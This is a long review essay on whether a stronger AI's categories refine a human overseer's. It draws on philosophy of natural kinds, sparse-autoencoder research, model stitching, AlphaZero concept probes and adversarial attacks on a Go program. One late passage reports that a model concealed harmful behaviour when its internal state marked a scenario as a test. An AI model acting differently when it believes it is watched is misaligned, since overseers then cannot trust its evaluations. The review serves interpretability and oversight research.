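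Kuhn thought people could understand categories they couldn't translate. A historian can learn Ptolemy's classification as one learns a language, but this makes people "bilinguals, not translators". A bilingual speaker has to remember which community she is talking to, because using one community's terms with the other risks miscommunication. Kuhn borrows an example from the linguist John Lyons. French has several words for floor coverings, including *tapis*, *paillasson* and *carpette*, and in any particular case one of them will fit the English "mat". But no single French sentence is true in exactly the situations where "the cat sat on the mat" is true. Listing all the French words wouldn't solve the problem, because *tapis* also applies to carpets that English speakers wouldn't call mats.

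Kuhn requires more for translation than a union of new kinds that matches the old one. Khalidi describes the philosopher Ian Hacking's version of this position, in which the kinds of two sciences may coincide or overlap, or one science may subdivide the other's lowest kinds. Hacking allows translation only when the kinds coincide. If a new science subdivides an old kind, the old kind is a union of new ones, but that union may not be a kind in the new science. The union is enough for an overseer who only wants her category reproduced. She would have reason to worry if she expected the category to appear as a unit in the other agent's reasoning.

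### Must natural kinds form a hierarchy?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) describes a natural kind as a grouping that reflects the structure of the natural world rather than people's interests and actions. Several philosophers have held that natural kinds form a hierarchy, so two kinds can overlap only if one contains the other. If so, and if a less capable and a more capable classifier both use natural kinds, their categories can differ in breadth but cannot partially overlap.

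Khalidi argues that the sciences are full of counterexamples. Fleas are both insects and parasites, flies are insects, and tapeworms are parasites but not insects. The stages larva, pupa and adult cut across the species of insects, and solid, liquid and gas cut across the chemical elements. Hacking had tried to exclude such cases by restricting the claim to "real kinds", about which there is always more to discover. He thought poisons, for instance, have little in common except that they can kill people. Khalidi replies that parasites are a real kind by this standard. Biologists have found that particular triggers start each stage of a parasite's development in a new host, which was not part of the original idea of a parasite.

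Khalidi holds that crosscutting classifications can coexist because they serve different interests. For example, a zoologist classifies animals by ancestry, while a parasitologist classifies some of the same animals by how they live with other organisms. Havstad (2020), in *Complexity Begets Crosscutting, Dooms Hierarchy*, argues that crosscutting also occurs within a single discipline. Her example is nuclear receptors, proteins that switch genes on or off in response to hormones and other molecules. She describes three equally legitimate ways of classifying them that crosscut one another, and attributes the crosscutting to the complexity of the receptors themselves. Havstad also cites Emma Tobin's 2010 distinction between crosscutting across two taxonomies, which can each still be a hierarchy, and crosscutting within one taxonomy, which prevents it from being a hierarchy.

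Some philosophers still look for a privileged set of kinds. Havstad quotes Laura Franklin-Hall's proposal that natural kinds are the categories that inquirers with different aims and cognitive abilities would all accept. This proposal resembles the natural abstraction hypothesis. Khalidi's examples do not refute it, because everyone could share some categories even if they don't share many others. But an overseer may need a concept outside the shared set. For example, someone watching for poisons needs the category "poison" whether or not it is a natural kind.

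Scientists can also use the common refinement of two crosscutting classifications. In *Natural Categories and Human Kinds*, Khalidi gives the example of atoms classified by atomic number and by mass. Carbon-12 and carbon-14 have the same atomic number but different masses, while carbon-14 and nitrogen-14 have nearly the same mass but different atomic numbers. A physicist who records both for every atom is using the common refinement.

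### Can experts still use a novice's categories?

Experts can usually state and apply the novice's category when asked. Chi and colleagues gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about problems of various types, including "inclined plane". One expert began with Newton's laws, conservation of energy and the conditions for using each. She then described angles, blocks and friction much as a novice had. She still had the novice's category, although experts didn't use it when they sorted problems by solution. Her full knowledge therefore refines the novice's categories, even though the categories she uses to solve problems do not.

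Teaching may depend on this ability. Wiser and Amin (2001), in *Is heat hot?*, report success with lessons that integrated the everyday view of heat into the scientific one. They contrast this with presenting the two views as equally valid alternatives, an idea young adolescents find difficult. To give such a lesson, a teacher has to understand what her pupils mean by "hot" and explain it in terms of physics.

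But human experts have special reasons to keep novices' categories. Every expert was once a novice, and she still has to talk to patients, clients and students who use the ordinary words. She also sees the same objects as novices, so an inclined plane remains obvious to her after she has learned to analyze problems in terms of energy. A more capable classifier that had never been a novice, or that received only a summary in terms of forces and energies, might be unable to recover the category "inclined plane".

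Experts and novices also have the same kind of brain, and in the physics experiment they used almost the same number of categories. The experts' advantage came from what they knew, so these studies are weak evidence about what happens when one agent can store and process far more than another. They do show that greater competence doesn't always bring finer categories, since the professor had fewer groups of force problems than the fourth-year student who was still learning to recognise them.

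## Do larger networks' features subdivide those of smaller ones?

Researchers can compare neural networks whose capacities differ far more than those of human experts and novices. They can also describe a single network with a shorter or longer list of categories. Most of the detailed evidence comes from lengthening the list, which makes the description finer but does not make the network more capable.

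### Features and dictionaries

As a language model processes text, its state at each layer is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A feature is a direction in this space along which the state moves when the text has a recognisable property, such as mentioning cats. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the state is roughly a sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its property is present.

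A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train to find these directions. Its encoder converts the state x into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get an approximation x̂ of the original state. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (penalty for active features)

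which favours accurate approximations that use few features at a time. The learned directions form a dictionary, and researchers choose its size in advance.

If we record only whether each feature is active, every feature divides the possible inputs into two groups. A dictionary of features then resembles an agent's set of categories, and its size is a kind of capacity. A feature in a small dictionary is a union of features in a large one if it is active on exactly the inputs where at least one of those larger-dictionary features is active.

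### Moving features between dictionaries

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The dictionaries ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. For each feature in a larger dictionary, they found the most similar feature in a smaller one, using the cosine of the angle between their directions as the measure of similarity (1 if identical, 0 if perpendicular). Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 879 (57 per cent) had a counterpart in the smallest with a similarity above 0.7, and the other 657 did not.

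They then added features from the larger dictionary to the smaller one, one at a time, and measured the change in its error. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier account of the same research, reports that 628 of the 657 features without a counterpart reduced the error. These features contained information that the small dictionary lacked, such as one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Of the 879 features with a counterpart, 598 increased the error, because the same information was then counted twice. These features had to replace their counterparts, and the replacements usually left fewer features active at a time.

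In the earlier account, about 35 per cent of features are new in general. Some of these would appear even without a difference in size, since Leask and colleagues found that 6 per cent of features had no counterpart between two dictionaries of the same size.

New features are not evidence against refinement, because a finer set of categories may include distinctions that the coarser one lacks. A test for nesting has to check whether the large dictionary can reproduce the small one's features. *Beyond Top Words* (2026) comes closer to this by fitting linear predictions in both directions between four dictionaries. Larger dictionaries predicted smaller ones better than the reverse on scientific abstracts and news reports, but the difference was less clear on newsgroup posts. Refinement would produce this asymmetry, but so would the larger dictionary having more features to predict from.

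Leask and colleagues also found that some features of a large dictionary each resemble several features of a small one. They explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and use one of each to describe a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one to describe the same square. The researchers concluded that the features of large dictionaries are often not basic units. But the combinations still refine the original categories. "Blue" is the union of "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle", and the nine features are the common refinement of colour and shape. They don't form a tree with the original categories, because each combination belongs to both a colour and a shape.

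To see how common such combinations are, the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one of their large dictionaries. It broke the feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people and German. Combinations of its 2,304 parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variation in the directions, leaving much of the large dictionary unexplained.

### Splitting and absorption

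When researchers enlarge a dictionary, a broad feature often splits into several narrower ones, as when "mathematics" becomes "algebra", "geometry" and so on. This is called feature splitting. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. One feature responded to words starting with "l" and another to words starting with "L". "Starts with L" in either case is the union of the two, so a split like this is a refinement.

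Splitting a feature doesn't always produce subcategories. A comment on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* points out that the new features could be alternatives that rarely occur together, or they could usually occur in mixtures, like the red, green and blue that make up a colour on a screen. A list of which features are active in a mixture loses most of the information because it leaves out their strengths.

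Chanin and colleagues found a less orderly form of splitting, which they named feature absorption. One feature in the Gemma dictionary seemed to detect words that start with S, but it stayed inactive on "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead, and its direction included some of the "starts with S" direction. Deleting this feature's contribution sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter. When the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

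Absorption results from the penalty for active features. Suppose a general property is present in 25 per cent of inputs and a special case of it in 5 per cent. With one feature for each, 0.30 features are active per input on average. If the special feature's direction includes the general one, the general feature can stay off whenever the special one is on. The average then falls to 0.25, and the approximation is just as accurate. Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned this arrangement. When the two properties were independent, it learned a correct feature for each.

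After absorption, the feature that looks like "starts with S" is no longer the union of its special cases, because "short" is missing. An overseer could still build her category from the dictionary by adding the feature for "short", but she would first have to notice it was missing. If she relied on one feature to detect deception, she could miss any type of deception that had its own feature.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds published by other researchers, and found more of it in larger and sparser dictionaries. They think their measure underestimates absorption because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature clearly takes its place.

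But the gap is in the dictionary. A linear readout trained directly on the network's states detected that "short" starts with S, and the model itself could name the letter. Absorption is therefore evidence about how a sparse description uses fewer active features. It doesn't show that the network lacks the general concept.

### Dictionaries that have to nest

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to preserve general features in a large dictionary. The autoencoder has to approximate the network's state several times, using only the first 2,048 features, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Training minimises the sum of the errors. The first group has to represent "short" without relying on a more specific feature in a later group, because one of the approximations uses the first group alone.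 Each smaller dictionary is the first part of the next one, so its categories are coarsenings of the larger dictionary's by construction.

With an average of 40 active features, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary dictionary of the same type. It needed one feature per letter on average, while the ordinary one needed three. It was also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. But it explained 70 per cent of the variation in the network's states instead of 72 per cent, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. This small loss of accuracy fits the theoretical results on the losses from forced nesting.

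*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that even with Matryoshka training, separate runs may produce different features. The resulting hierarchy is therefore one workable way to describe the network, but not necessarily the one the network uses.

Ordinary dictionaries may also nest better than the work on splitting suggests. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, suppose that a network's states are sums of a few items from a long fixed list of "atoms". They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small for the whole list will approximately recover the most common atoms rather than blends of them. For example, someone with few words who used one for "tree beside a pavement" would need a second, "no pavement", to describe a tree in a field. Separate words for "tree" and "pavement" would serve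 her better. A larger dictionary would keep the smaller one's atoms and add rarer ones.

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers for search and comparison. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072. The comparison starts from the small dictionary, as a test of nesting should. A matched feature is already in the larger dictionary, so it doesn't have to be a union of that dictionary's features. The result doesn't show whether the other 30 per cent are unions of larger dictionaries' features or crosscut them.

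The theory also predicts that general features lost through splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough to include both them and their special cases. Peng and colleagues found examples of this among features for word beginnings, places and species, but Chanin and colleagues doubted that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity could fix absorption. The two groups studied different kinds of model, and the largest published dictionaries that Chanin's group tested were half the size of the largest in Peng's later work.

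### Networks of different sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, compared the networks themselves, using three pairs of language models, each with a smaller and a larger model from the same family. For each pair, they fitted two affine maps, one in each direction, between a layer of one network and a layer of the other. An affine map multiplies the network's state at that layer by a fixed matrix and adds a constant vector. They ran one network up to the chosen layer, mapped its state into the second network's space, and used the second network to finish predicting the next word. The table shows how much higher the prediction loss was than when the second network ran alone.

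| Pair of networks | From larger to smaller | From smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million and 160 million parameters | 17% | 27% |
| GPT-2, small and medium | 9% | 11% |
| Gemma-2, 2 billion and 9 billion parameters | 8% | 39% |

If the smaller network's features were simple functions of the larger one's, the losses from larger to smaller would be close to zero. These losses are lower than those in the other direction for all three pairs, but still substantial. The smaller Gemma model did worse with the state mapped from the larger one than with its own state, so an affine map from that one layer failed to recover some of what the smaller model uses. The missing information could be in another layer, or in a form that an affine map can't extract.

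Chen and colleagues also mapped the smaller network's state into the larger one's space and back, which raised the loss by less than 1 per cent. This is weak evidence that the larger network has the smaller one's features, because the larger network does no computation on the round trip. The state only passes through a space with more dimensions, and the researchers had trained the two maps to undo each other.

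A result on readouts for yes-or-no properties of a text is more useful for oversight. The researchers trained these readouts on the smaller Pythia model, then applied them to the larger model's states after mapping those states into the smaller model's space. Averaged over eight datasets, they were about as accurate as readouts trained directly on the larger model. These concepts transferred between the two networks, although the larger was only a little over twice the size of the smaller.

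Some features transferred badly. For the GPT-2 pair, Chen and colleagues separated structural features, such as one for the last comma in a list, from semantic ones, such as one for food. They had another language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the topic, and counted a feature as structural if it stayed active. When they moved the smaller model's features to the larger model, structural features mostly kept their effect on predictions, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. With the Gemma pair, directions that made a model answer in a particular language worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and tended to work better for more common languages.

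Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger network may use most of its extra dimensions for more specific meanings, while the structural core stays much the same. If so, the larger network's features would come close to refining the smaller one's, but the experiment doesn't test this. A semantic feature that fails to transfer might have split into parts that an affine map can't reassemble, or the larger network might divide the subject differently. The networks in each of the three pairs also belong to the same family and share training data, so they are more likely to agree than an overseer and an AI with different histories.

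### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that as models grow and improve, their internal representations converge on one ideal representation that reflects the statistical structure of the world. This should happen even if one model learns from images and another from text.

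The main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. Researchers give two networks the same items, find the ten that each network places closest to a given item, and count how many appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap grew as models got better. But *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that the trend was limited to this measure.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, examined whether the similarity scores are reliable. A model's size can inflate its scores, so they corrected each score for the similarity that would appear by chance. After the correction, the upward trend largely disappeared from measures of overall geometry but remained in measures of neighbour overlap. Larger models were more alike in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. *What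 Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) summarises these results.

However, models can agree less about fine detail than about broad structure. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared pairs of language models at several scales. Agreement was about 0.10 within the smallest neighbourhoods, which contained 0.5 per cent of the texts, and about 0.53 over the whole set. Two models that share broad categories but subdivide them differently could produce this pattern. But the size of the neighbourhoods also affects such results. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined another critique, which took the collapse of neighbour overlap on larger sets of items as evidence that models share only coarse structure. The paper attributes the collapse at least partly to the method, because a fixed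 number of neighbours covers a smaller distance when there are more items.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that similarity scores can't determine what a representation is about. Two networks could place the same pictures close together, one because they show dogs and the other because they show grass. This difference matters to an overseer who wants to use one network's concept in another.

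### A test that has a direction

Overall similarity can't show whether one network's categories refine another's, because it is the same in both directions and refinement is not. It can even be higher for an AI whose categories cut across the overseer's than for one whose categories nest perfectly within them. Suppose the overseer's categories are {1,2,3} and {4,5,6}, and similarity is the number of pairs of states, out of 15, that she and the AI either both group together or both separate. If the AI gives every state its own category, they agree on 9 pairs, since the AI separates all six pairs that she groups. If its categories are {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}, they agree on 10, even though {3,4} contains a state from each of her categories. Only the first AI's categories always determine which of her categories a state belongs to, but that AI scores lower because the measure counts extra detail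 as disagreement.

A suitable test would train a simple readout to predict each of the smaller network's features from the larger network's state, then measure how much of each feature's entropy remains unexplained on inputs the readout hasn't seen. A low share for nearly every feature would support nesting. Predicting the larger network's features from the smaller network's state would show how much detail the larger network adds.

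Such a test needs at least two controls. The first is to compare networks of equal size that differ only in their random starting weights, which would show how much of the unexplained share is unrelated to capacity. The second is to repeat the test on an untrained large network, which would show how much of the success comes from representing the input in many dimensions. Even with both controls, a good prediction would show only that a simple readout of the concept exists. Researchers would need interchange interventions to find out whether the larger network uses the concept.

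*Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues, 2026) includes parts of this test. It uses networks of sixteen sizes from five families, and pictures of the same 16,384 astronomical objects from two surveys. For each network, the paper fits a linear map from the network's representation of one survey's pictures to its representation of the other's. The map raised the average neighbour overlap from 2.2 to 4.2 per cent, with 0.3 per cent expected by chance. It helped more in larger networks, although the overlap remained low. When the paper compared different networks on the same pictures, how much the map helped depended on which network was mapped to which.

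*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) compared networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes using a directional score. Scores were almost always higher from images to text than from text to images, and the gap was about as large for an image network with 5.7 million parameters as for one with 7 billion. In this comparison, the direction of the asymmetry depended on the kind of data the networks processed, and their size had no systematic effect on it.

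## Do strong AI systems keep the distinctions that people make?

If an overseer's categories are coarsenings of a stronger AI's, then the AI can make every distinction she makes. Researchers can test this prediction on systems that already outperform people at some task. When the prediction seems to fail, they have to find out whether the AI has lost the distinction or just doesn't use it. A distinction is lost if no reasonable readout of the AI's state can separate the cases that people separate, and unused if a readout can separate them but the AI's choices don't depend on the difference. An overseer can still monitor an unused distinction, but she can't read a lost one from the AI.

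### Human concepts in a chess program

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it can't have picked up human concepts by imitation. This makes it a cleaner test than a language model. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and a prediction of the result. A search procedure uses these outputs to look ahead.

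McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear readouts to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took some concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose developers had written formulas for concepts such as king safety and threats. They programmed another 116 themselves, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained each readout on between 50,000 and 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions. They repeated this for every layer of the network and at many stages of its training.

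The readouts generally did poorly on an untrained network and on the raw description of the board. From about 32,000 training steps onward, their accuracy rose steeply across roughly the first ten of the network's 20 layers. Training had therefore made the concepts easier to extract, which we would not expect from the triviality argument alone. The final accuracy was high for many concepts, though not perfect.

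McGrath and colleagues tested which concepts mattered by fitting a formula that predicts the network's evaluation of a position from six of Stockfish's broad concepts. Material, the value of each side's pieces, gained weight early in training, and king safety, threats and mobility became important later. A separate formula based only on the number of each type of piece gave knights and rooks roughly the values found in chess books.

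The sixth concept, imbalance, adjusts the value of each piece for the other pieces on the board. Its weight in the formula was close to zero. Readouts could detect it in the network's early layers but not in the last layer before the outputs. The network apparently computes something like imbalance, makes little direct use of it in judging the position, and no longer represents it by the last layer. But the formula shows only correlations, so confirming that the network's evaluation doesn't depend on imbalance would require intervening on the network.

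### Concepts that fade

Two of the concepts became harder to predict from AlphaZero's network as it improved. The network's agreement with Stockfish's measure of threats rose during training and then fell. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's measure of material also became less predictable from the later layers.

A stronger player might lose these distinctions because it has found better ones. But Stockfish's formulas are only a programmer's approximation of what players mean by a threat, so the network may instead have moved closer to the intended concept. The errors in another readout, for Stockfish's total score, show how this could happen. McGrath and colleagues examined the most extreme errors and found 12 positions where the readout was more favourable to White than Stockfish was. In all 12, White could take Black's queen as part of an exchange. The researchers suggest that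 the network has to account for such captures, while Stockfish's formula can leave them out because a different part of the program follows exchanges to the end. A human player would surely count the queen as lost in these positions.

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues describe a different kind of fading, in which human concepts become harder to detect from one layer to the next within a single network. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. They used 1,500 expert-labelled positions to train readouts for six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (squares where a knight is hard to drive away). The best method was right about 80 to 85 per cent of the time in the early layers, but by layer 15 of 18 accuracy had typically fallen to between 50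 and 65 per cent, where 50 per cent is chance.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that a network thinks less like a human as it becomes more capable. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it compares layers within one player rather than players of different strength. The last layers only have to select a move. A network could use control of the centre in layer 5 to narrow down the moves and no longer need it by layer 15. A person who has decided on a move may likewise stop thinking about the reasons for it. The early layers are also close to the raw description of the board, so a readout there may succeed partly by working from that description.

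The other experiment tests more directly whether a concept survives in new situations. In Chess960, the back-row pieces start in a shuffled order, so memorised openings are useless. Readouts trained on ordinary chess lost between 1 and 12 percentage points of accuracy on 240 Chess960 positions (10 to 20 per cent, according to the paper's summary). Even control of the centre, which means the same thing in both games, became slightly harder to detect. The result shows that the network's concepts are tied to familiar positions, but the network plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level, so it is no longer the stronger player in the unfamiliar ones.

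*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from the University of Chicago, separates two questions that these studies tend to combine: whether an AI will learn a human concept at all, and whether its version will later drift from the human one. The essay predicts little drift in everyday concepts such as "dog", since there may be no better way to recognise dogs than by the features people already use. It predicts much more drift in theoretical concepts, where people keep replacing old ideas with more useful ones. It also predicts that an AI will invent many specialised concepts for particular activities, such as chess. Evidence from AlphaZero only partly supports the essay's view, because "threats" and "material" drifted but many other human concepts were still readable at the end of training.

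### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from the other side and looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They defined a concept as a direction v in the network's internal space. For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and several inferior ones. If z⁺ is the network's state at some step of the preferred line and z⁻ its state at the same step of an inferior one, the researchers looked for the direction that

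minimises the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step.

The quantity v·z measures how strongly the concept is present, so the constraint requires the preferred line to have at least as much of the concept throughout. Keeping the entries small leaves most of them at zero. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

This produces many candidates, many of them already familiar to people or useful in only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tried teaching each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in positions where the concept applied. They kept only the concepts that helped this version with new examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. Of the remaining concepts, they kept only those whose directions were easier to reconstruct from the network's states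 during AlphaZero's own games than during grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1 per cent. The last step measures novelty inside AlphaZero's network, so it can't rule out that some player understands the idea but has never had a chance to show it in a game.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts, three or four each. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 afterwards. All four improved, one from none out of 12 to five, and another only from six out of 16 to seven out of 15. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

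Schut and colleagues acknowledge that with four players this is only a proof of concept. The study also had no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions. The players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, although the researchers think this is less likely with such experienced players.

The concepts do not look like subdivisions of human ones. Schut and colleagues illustrate one of them with two puzzles. In the first, White provokes a small weakness near the black king and later gives up the queen for two lesser pieces, with no immediate gain. In the second, White makes a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. A chess teacher would probably assign these to different themes, and the researchers say it isn't clear exactly what the examples have in common. AlphaZero's concept overlaps with "queen sacrifice", but neither category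 contains the other. "Queen sacrifice" covers the first puzzle and many positions outside AlphaZero's concept, while AlphaZero's concept also covers the second puzzle, which the researchers don't describe as a queen sacrifice.

AlphaZero may still have the category "queen sacrifice", because a network with thousands of directions can represent both the human category and the new one. The search for novel concepts finds the detail that AlphaZero adds, H(AI | overseer), but the coarsening claim depends on the human detail that AlphaZero lacks, H(overseer | AI). Schut and colleagues' diagram includes a region for knowledge that only people have, but their method doesn't explore it.

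A strong AI might permanently lack some distinctions that people make because it was trained for a different purpose. AlphaZero trained to play the best move against itself, while a human player may exploit an opponent's tiredness, lack of time or limited skill. A coach might sort positions by how likely a tired opponent is to go wrong, a category that would not have helped AlphaZero in training.

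### Circular groups in Go

In the board game Go, players surround territory with stones, and a connected group of stones is removed when the opponent fills every empty point next to it. The best programs have beaten the best people for years. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that a specially trained opponent could beat one of these programs, KataGo, because KataGo misjudged positions in which a group of its own stones formed a closed loop. KataGo failed to protect such a group until it was too late, although a human could easily have saved it. The opponent was not a better player in general. An expert who analysed the games thought the opponent's overall skill at Go might be low, and that it might sometimes misjudge circular groups too.

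Here the person and the program have the same purpose, to win, and the program is far more capable, yet the person distinguishes "safe" from "in danger" more accurately in these positions. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it handle circular groups poorly. These groups are normally very rare, which helps explain why such a strong program has this weakness. Suppose a circular group is in danger in one position out of 10,000, and the program always treats it as safe. This mistake adds only 0.01 per cent to the program's error rate, so training does little to correct it. If an opponent can steer the game so that half the positions are of this kind, the error rate from this mistake rises to 50 per cent.

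The games alone don't show whether the program loses the distinction or just doesn't use it. The program receives the whole board, so its input contains the information. A readout might detect in its network that a group is in danger, even though its moves ignore the danger. If so, an overseer could use the readout as an alarm. If the network never computes that the stones form a loop, she would need a separate program to check for loops.

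Developers have had only limited success in closing the gap. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training on hand-made examples of such positions, repeated training against new attackers, and a different network design. Some stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly by using variations on the same weakness. The programs had evidently learned to recognise the examples better than the general idea, whereas a person who can follow a chain of stones around the board doesn't need to be taught each shape of loop separately.

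### Where human judgement adds information

The weakness involving circular groups was found by training an opponent to look for one. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) describes a way to look for missing distinctions using ordinary records of what people and algorithms predicted. Its main example is atelectasis, the partial or complete collapse of a lung, which both doctors and algorithms try to diagnose from chest X-rays.

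Suppose two patients have identical X-rays, and a doctor correctly says that one has a collapsed lung and the other doesn't. She must know something that isn't in the X-ray. Identical X-rays hardly ever occur, so Alur and colleagues look instead for groups of patients whom no algorithm in some chosen class F can usefully tell apart. If X is the X-ray and Y is the diagnosis (1 for a collapsed lung, 0 otherwise), a group S is indistinguishable up to a small tolerance α when

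|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α for every prediction rule f in F.

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so within such a group, no rule in the class gives predictions that vary much with the truth. Alur and colleagues divide all the patients into such groups and check whether the doctor's predictions vary with the truth inside any of them.

They prove that if so, combining the doctor's prediction with the group beats every algorithm in the class F. In each group, the best straight-line prediction from her judgement Ŷ has an average squared error lower than that of any f in F by at least 4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α. For example, suppose half the patients in a group have a collapsed lung and α is zero. No algorithm in F can do better than answering "50 per cent" for everyone, which gives an error of 0.25. If the doctor is right about 70 per cent of the patients with a collapsed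 lung and 70 per cent of the others, the covariance is 0.10, so the error must fall by at least 0.04. Answering "70 per cent" when she says yes and "30 per cent" when she says no gives an error of 0.21, which is lower by exactly 0.04.

A positive result means that the doctor makes a distinction the AI doesn't. The group serves as an AI cell, and the doctor's verdict separates cases within it, so H(overseer | AI) is positive if we count only what rules in F can extract from the X-ray. The test is stricter than a test for crosscutting because it ignores differences irrelevant to the diagnosis, so a negative result doesn't show that the doctor's categories are coarsenings of the AI's.

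On average, people didn't outperform the algorithms in the experiments. But in the X-ray task, Alur and colleagues identified a subset of nearly 30 per cent of the patients for whom human judgement could improve the predictions. Human judgement also added a lot where several algorithms agreed. Agreement among AIs therefore doesn't show that they have noticed everything a person would.

The doctor may add information because she has data the algorithm lacks, such as findings from examining the patient, or because she applies a rule outside F to the X-ray. The choice of F helps distinguish these explanations. If F contains only simple rules, she may be using a better rule, and a more powerful algorithm might match her. If F contains every rule that a person could plausibly apply to an X-ray, any information she adds must come from other data. In that case, an overseer can use the result to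 decide what data to give the AI, but it isn't evidence that an AI with the same data would draw its categories differently.

### Categories in language models

Language models learn from human writing, so one would expect them to keep more human distinctions than AlphaZero does. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) compares how models and people group concepts in terms of the trade-off between keeping categories compact and preserving meaning. For example, someone who hears that a large brown Labrador was barking loudly near a playground may remember only "big scary dog near kids", which leaves out the breed and colour but is still enough for deciding where to walk. The paper reports that models' groupings broadly match human categories such as birds or furniture, but reflect finer differences, such as how typical people think each bird is, much less well.

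This result may not refute the coarsening claim, although people seem to have the finer structure and the claim predicts the reverse. Tree experts and novices also disagree about which trees are typical, but they still agree on what is a tree. The comparison also relies on distances between the models' internal representations of words, and a readout trained on people's ratings might recover the finer differences even if they have little effect on those distances. *From Tokens to Thoughts* describes its measures as a proxy that doesn't capture every aspect of human abstraction.

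*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, is more informative about whether a model uses human concepts. The researchers look for directions in a model's state that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later. To find them, they calculate how a small change in the state at one layer changes the final state, from which the model picks its next word. They average this effect over a thousand texts so that it reflects a general readiness to say the word, not the word's role in one text. They call this method the Jacobian lens. The J-space is their name for the set of states that a few of these directions can describe.

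The lens often finds words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read faulty code, for example, the lens showed that the model had noticed a bug. The researchers also suppressed the J-space to test whether the model uses its contents. The model could still write fluently and parse its input, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. In safety evaluations, the J-space sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional", and deleting them could make the model show harmful behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. An overseer needs distinctions that it can read and that the model uses, and the distinction between a test and real use met both conditions.

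Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, compares the automatic processing outside it to the brain circuits that adjust a reader's posture. People can still understand some of these features. For example, some language models keep track of how many characters are in a line of text, which anyone can understand even if the model isn't about to mention it. But an overseer who relies on what the model can put into words will miss distinctions that affect the model's behaviour only through this automatic processing.

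A word in the J-space doesn't guarantee a shared concept either. The lens has one direction for each token (a word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary), so it can only describe a state in tokens that people already use. If the model reasoned with a category that no single token names, the basic lens would show the nearest words or nothing useful. If "bug" appears in the J-space for code that a reviewer would pass, the model's boundary for what counts as a bug may differ from hers.

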